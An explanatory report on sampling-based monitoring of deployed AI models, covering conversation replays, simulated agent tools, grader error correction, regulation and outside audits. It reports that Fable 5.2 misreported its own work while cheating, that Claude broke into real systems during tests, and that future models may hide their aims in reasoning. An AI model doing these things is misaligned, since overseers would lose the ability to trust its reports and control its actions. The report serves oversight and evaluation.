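GPT-5.2 rarely identified replays of its own old conversations as tests, as the earlier table shows. But a developer checking a new model has to replay an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style remains detectable even after another model rewrites the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which OpenAI did for its forecasts.

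Replays also leave out some traffic. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allowed it, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Even a large set of replays can miss rare failures. A million replays have less than a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

Outsiders can use public conversations instead. Forecasts from WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common.

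### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to replay because its actions change the system it works on. Suppose an agent deleted duplicate files from a company's server last month. Those files are gone, so a new model can't repeat the job. If the developer runs the new model on the live server instead, the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the agent's tools. When the agent tries to read a file or run a command, the simulator returns a plausible result. It can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, and records of past tool responses. It can also read from some live services but can't change them. This resembles a flight test in which a surrogate replaces the nuclear material, since both leave out the part that would do the damage.

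In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw pairs of agent sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. A basic simulator fooled it 11.6 percent of the time. Giving the simulator all the extra information raised this to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable. GPT-5.4 also ran the simulator, so it may have failed to notice its own errors. The original conversation also helps the simulator least when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a realistic answer.

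### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even a perfectly realistic test depends on its grader. An operator can correct for the grader's mistakes if it knows the grader's sensitivity to bad answers and its specificity, the share of good answers that it passes. If p is the true share of bad answers, then:

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts bad answers that the grader catches and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction:

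true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent flags 3 percent of the bank's answers. The true rate of bad answers is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3 percent. Among 10,000 answers, about 128 are bad, and the grader flags 103 of them. It also flags 197 good ones, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong.

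When failures are rare, the result depends mainly on the specificity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if 3% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 98% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 98% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 98.5% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 97.5% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 97% | 0% |

An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity changes the estimated rate less than an error of half a point in the specificity. To measure a specificity of 98 percent to within half a point, the bank needs about 3,000 answers that experts have judged good, and must count how many of them the grader flags. If the formula gives a negative rate, either chance has affected the sample or the assumed specificity is too low.

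Comparisons between two versions are more robust. If the grader makes the same mistakes on both, the false alarms largely cancel out, and the difference in flagged rates is 0.78 times the true difference. But a new version that writes longer or more confident answers could mislead the grader more often.

A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't prove that a grader is useful. If 1.3 percent of answers are bad, a grader that passes every answer agrees with a perfect expert 98.7 percent of the time. The grader in the example catches four fifths of the bad answers, yet its agreement rate is only 97.8 percent. An operator should measure sensitivity and specificity separately.

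Experts also disagree with one another. In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, clinicians who judged the same answers agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. On questions like these, the correction gives the rate at which a particular panel would object, which might change with a different panel.

Researchers can rarely check a model's judgments against known answers, but they could when GPT-5.2 tried to identify tests, because they knew where every transcript came from. Its sensitivity was at least 98.9 percent and its specificity was 94.6 percent. A grader with that specificity would flag about 5 percent of answers even if every answer were good. Graders' accuracy will differ from task to task, so these figures can't replace a check on the operator's own data.

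Some misbehaviour is visible only in the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't read. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders, the average error in the WildChat forecasts for such misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers expect reasoning to become less useful if future models write down less of it or learn to hide their aims.

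Human review of the flags can fail too. When a grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice skimmed the transcripts and at first took the flags for false alarms, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had described. Reviewers should check what a model did before accepting its explanation.

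## What would a sampling programme for a deployed model look like?

The main public rules on monitoring AI don't set how many conversations a provider should check, how often it should check them, or what error rate is acceptable. A provider has to decide this itself, starting from what regulators ask for and what other companies do.

### What the rules ask for

For NIST's March 2026 study of monitoring, Rao and colleagues heard from 33 federal employees, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a workshop of NIST's AI Consortium. They sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the literature into six categories. Grading a random sample of conversations helps with some of these more than others:

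| Category | NIST's question | What graded conversations can show |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | How often answers are wrong |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Differences between servers, if the log names the server |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Visible confusion or flattery, but not what users think |
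| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Common attacks, but rarely new ones |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Breaches that appear in the text |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Very little |

Operational monitoring got less attention than most other kinds of monitoring in the workshops and the literature, although Anthropic's server faults in 2025 were operational problems.

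Several of the gaps the study identifies concern basic parts of a sampling plan. Participants wanted a baseline for normal performance and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. They also lacked reliable sets of correct answers to grade against. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results, and another said it was unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. Providers also have trouble collecting logs from scattered systems, so it is hard to compile a complete list to sample from. The study doesn't measure how common these complaints are.

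Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. High-risk uses include hiring, education, law enforcement and credit. The duty would apply to a model that scores loan applicants, but normally not to a chatbot that quotes bank fees.

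The start date of this duty is unclear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the act's requirements. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Those for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices start on August 2, 2028.

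But the postponement covers only sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 72's monitoring duty is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the duty as applicable since August 2, 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. This appears to mean that a provider must already monitor whether its system meets requirements that don't yet apply. The duty will probably have little practical effect until those requirements apply.

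Article 72 lets providers set the sample size, error rate and frequency in their own plans. The amendments move towards more freedom for providers. The European Commission proposed dropping a harmonised monitoring plan, according to a summary from the Council of the European Union, and Cooley reports that the final law gives more flexibility to companies just above the small-business threshold.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that serves as a medical device in the United States. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, under a rule that predates modern AI. The agency can also order a study of a particular device after it reaches the market. For software, Dolin and colleagues note that FDA guidance emphasises "statistically valid" monitoring of performance in real use. Statistically valid monitoring needs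 known error rates, but the phrase doesn't specify what they should be, and FDA guidance is not binding.

European guidance on medical devices is slightly more specific. A manufacturer's surveillance plan must state the frequency and methods of monitoring, according to RAPS's *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations*, but the manufacturer chooses them. The US weapons programme, by contrast, has a sample size, a detection goal and a yearly cycle.

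### What companies disclose

AI companies publish some results from their own traffic, such as OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress, but say less about the sampling behind them. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method of replaying conversations can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The disclosures described here don't include the corresponding figures for routine monitoring, which are how many customer conversations a company grades each month and how rare a fault it expects to find.

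Privacy limits how much a company can read. Rao and colleagues cite Clio, an Anthropic tool that reports patterns across many conversations. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary might show that thousands of people asked about medicines, but not whether the model gave the right doses. Even with names removed, the time and details of an agent's actions may be enough to identify its user.

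A company has more freedom with records of its own tests. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and companies, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

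Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Sampling couldn't have replaced this search, because these incidents occurred only about once per 120 million transcripts. A random sample of the 472 million unflagged transcripts could still show whether the first scan missed internet access in many of them.

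An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company monitors its staff's use of its models, covering automated review of logs, tests of that review, and tools that block actions. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the report, lists an instance of unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources.

In METR's October 2026 assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the claim that models with unintended aims posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld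 from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods were sensitive enough to detect a higher risk, so a clean result was weaker evidence. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves.

### A plan for 20,000 conversations a month

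Suppose a company runs a general assistant that holds two million conversations a month. It employs 13 reviewers, who can grade 20,000 conversations a month at six minutes each. The company samples whole conversations and sorts them into four strata. It assigns each conversation to the first stratum that fits:

| Stratum | Conversations a month | Graded | Bad conversations a month at the detection limit |
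|---|---|---|---|
| Health, self-harm and money (high-risk) | 100,000 | 5,000 | 46 |
| Agent tasks | 300,000 | 5,000 | 138 |
| Other languages than English | 600,000 | 5,000 | 276 |
| Everything else | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 460 |

With 5,000 tests in a stratum, the company has a 90 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 0.046 percent of that stratum's conversations, or about one in 2,170. If a fault affects all strata equally, the company can combine all 20,000 tests, which gives it the same chance of finding a fault that affects 0.012 percent of the traffic.

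Stratification helps most with the smallest group. If 46 of the 100,000 high-risk conversations are bad and there are no other failures, the fault affects 0.0023 percent of all traffic. A simple random sample of 20,000 would have a 37 percent chance of finding it, compared with 90 percent for the stratified sample.

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every bad conversation. If they recognise only 80 percent, the limits rise to 0.058 percent of a stratum and 0.014 percent of the traffic. The limits apply only to conversations the company is allowed to read.

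### Moving half the budget

The company could use 10,000 of its 20,000 gradings for something else. The table shows the smallest fault that the routine sample would then find at 90 percent confidence, again with perfect reviewers:

| Use of the budget | High-risk stratum | Each other stratum | All traffic, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.046% | 0.046% | 0.012% |
| Half to the high-risk stratum | 0.023% | 0.069% | 0.012% |
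| Half to tests after changes | 0.092% | 0.092% | 0.023% |
| Half to checking graders | 0.092% | 0.092% | 0.023% |

With 10,000 tests in the high-risk stratum, the company can find a fault that produces as few as 23 bad conversations a month, down from 46. In the largest stratum, the smallest fault it can find rises from 460 bad conversations a month to about 690. If the strata have similar failure rates, the margin of error for the overall failure rate also widens by about 22 percent, because half the reviewers' time goes to a twentieth of the traffic.

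Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a high-risk failure is. If the company grades n of a stratum's N conversations, an average of N/n bad conversations occur for each one that it samples. With h as the harm from one bad conversation, the expected harm before discovery is h × N/n. If faults are equally likely to arise in every stratum, the total is lowest when the sample from each is proportional to:

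√(h × N)

This rule gives the high-risk stratum a quarter of the budget if a failure there is about six times as harmful as one elsewhere, and half if it is about 54 times as harmful. A wrong medicine dose could easily be that much more harmful than a clumsy translation.

*Tests after changes.* Suppose the company makes five changes a month and grades 2,000 conversations from the first day after each. If a change introduces a fault in one conversation in 1,000, these tests have an 86 percent chance of finding it, compared with 49 percent under the equal split, which takes about 667 conversations from each day. But if a fault of the same size arises without a change, the chance of finding it in the first day's sample falls from 49 to 28 percent, because the routine sample is half as large. The gain also shrinks if changes are more frequent. With 20 a month, each gets only 500 tests, which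 have a 90 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 0.46 percent of conversations.

*Checking graders.* The chance of detecting a rare fault depends on the number of gradings multiplied by the graders' sensitivity. At 80 percent sensitivity, a budget of 20,000 gradings is equivalent to 16,000 perfect ones. Suppose that checking and retraining the graders would raise sensitivity to 95 percent. If this took half the budget, the remaining 10,000 gradings would be equivalent to only 9,500 perfect ones. If it took 2,000 gradings, the remaining 18,000 would be equivalent to 17,100, a small gain. Checking and retraining improve detection only if they take less than about 3,200 gradings from the budget.

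The company needs to do some checking of its reviewers' work to know its real detection limit, even if the checking doesn't improve the reviewers. Regrading random conversations is a poor way to measure sensitivity when failures are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is bad, 10,000 regraded conversations contain only about ten bad ones. The company learns more by adding conversations with known faults to the reviewers' normal work. With 250 of these, it can measure a sensitivity of 80 percent to within about five percentage points.

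A reasonable plan combines all three uses:

| Use | Gradings a month | Smallest fault found at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sample, high-risk stratum | 5,000 | 0.046% of the stratum |
| Routine sample, other three strata | 2,000 each | 0.12% of each stratum |
| New versions, up to three a month | 2,000 each | 0.12% of conversations with the new version |
| Checks on graders | 2,000 | |
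| Reserve for investigations | 1,000 | |

This plan suits a company that considers a high-risk failure roughly 40 times as bad as an ordinary one. If the company makes more than three changes a month, it can check the smaller ones with stored questions whose answers a program can mark.

### The calendar and the triggers

The company spreads the routine sample over the month, so that a fault which starts on the second day doesn't wait until the next monthly test:

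| When | Task |
|---|---|
| Every day | Grade about 370 random conversations and update the CUSUM total for each stratum |
| At each new version | Release it to 5 percent of users and grade 2,000 of their conversations before going further |
| Every month | Regrade 1,750 conversations, add 250 with known faults, and report the results |
| Every quarter | Write new faulty examples, review the strata, and try new methods of misuse |
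| Every year | Commission an outside audit and report to the board and the public |

Grading 2,000 conversations takes 200 hours, so all 13 reviewers can test a new version in about two working days if they put other work aside. Releasing the version to only 5 percent of users, who hold about 3,300 conversations a day, limits the damage during the test. A fault in one conversation in 1,000 would then produce about seven bad conversations in two days, compared with 133 in a full release.

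Some events should trigger extra tests even if the totals look normal. They include a jump in complaints, a change in a law or medical guideline that the assistant explains, and a report of a new way around another company's safeguards.

Each trigger needs a deadline, to avoid delays like those in the weapons investigations. The company might set these:

- If a reviewer confirms one severe failure, the person on duty contains it the same day.
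- If a CUSUM total passes half its threshold, the team spends the reserve on that stratum within two days. In an ordinary stratum, 1,000 extra gradings are equal to 15 days of routine sampling.
- If a total reaches the threshold, the safety officer decides within two working days whether to roll back, restrict a feature or keep investigating.
- If the team completes less than 90 percent of the planned tests in any stratum, it reports the shortfall as a finding.

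### Records and reporting lines

For each month and stratum, the company should record how many conversations took place, how many were off limits to reviewers, how many reviewers were due to grade, and how many they graded. It should also record the versions of the weights, serving stack, scaffold and grading instructions. If someone cancels or alters a test, the record should include that person's name and reason.

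In a monthly report, the company might state that it planned 5,000 tests in the high-risk stratum, completed 4,600 and found two failures. It could say with 90 percent confidence that the failure rate was below 0.12 percent, before allowing for failures the reviewers missed.

Over a year, the high-risk sample grows to 60,000 conversations. If they were all clean, the limit for a fault present all year would be about 0.004 percent. The company should report the limit for the current version separately.

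The head of monitoring should not report to the manager in charge of releases, because that manager has a reason to prefer good news. In the example, the head of monitoring reports each month to a safety officer who can order a rollback. Her yearly report lists anything that hampered the tests and goes to the board unaltered, as the weapons laboratories' reports go to the president. A few engineers from another team write a separate report challenging her conclusions. If customers run the assistant in their own products, the company tells them about confirmed faults, and they tell the company about faults they find.

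### Who should do the testing?

This still leaves the company judging its own product. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Another noted that outside evaluations are often one-off. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues for assessing a whole company periodically, instead of one model at its public release.

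The strongest practical evidence for involving outsiders in these cases comes from Anthropic, where a missing set of transcripts was discovered because staff had to hand material to METR. This was one case, and a lucky one, but it fits what auditors found in the weapons programme, where the main problem was missing tests and records.

Confidentiality reduces what the public learns from outside assessments. METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out. In November, by contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence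 could help other developers advance faster. That concern is plausible for research methods, but much less so for a count of wrong answers to customers.

Access has improved at one company, Anthropic. In October 2026, it said it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, with company computers and desks, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analyses (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic still had a veto over the October review, though it made no redactions.

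Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges is right that the evaluators don't have the same authority, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The social ties are a reason for caution, but they did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic's report in October.

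Outside testing can take little work if the outsider audits the company's sampling instead of repeating it. In the example, an auditor could regrade 1,000 of the 20,000 conversations each month, which takes about 100 hours. If 1 percent of conversations are bad and the company's reviewers pass half of those, the auditor has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such mistake. If only 0.05 percent are bad, the chance falls to 22 percent, so this audit can reliably expose careless grading only when faults are common.

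For rare faults, the auditor can add 100 faulty conversations of its own to the review queue without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the company claims a sensitivity of 80 percent and the reviewers catch only 50 of the 100, the claim is clearly too high. The auditor can do this on the company's computers, so private conversations never leave those machines.

The auditor also has to draw the sample itself, from a list it has checked against another record, such as the company's computing bills. Otherwise, the company could leave out awkward conversations, deliberately or by mistake. A company that can't show an auditor private conversations can still show how many it excluded and why. The contract should let the auditor disclose any missed test or refused access request without the company's consent. In its November assessment, METR had a similar right to disclose that Anthropic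 had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.
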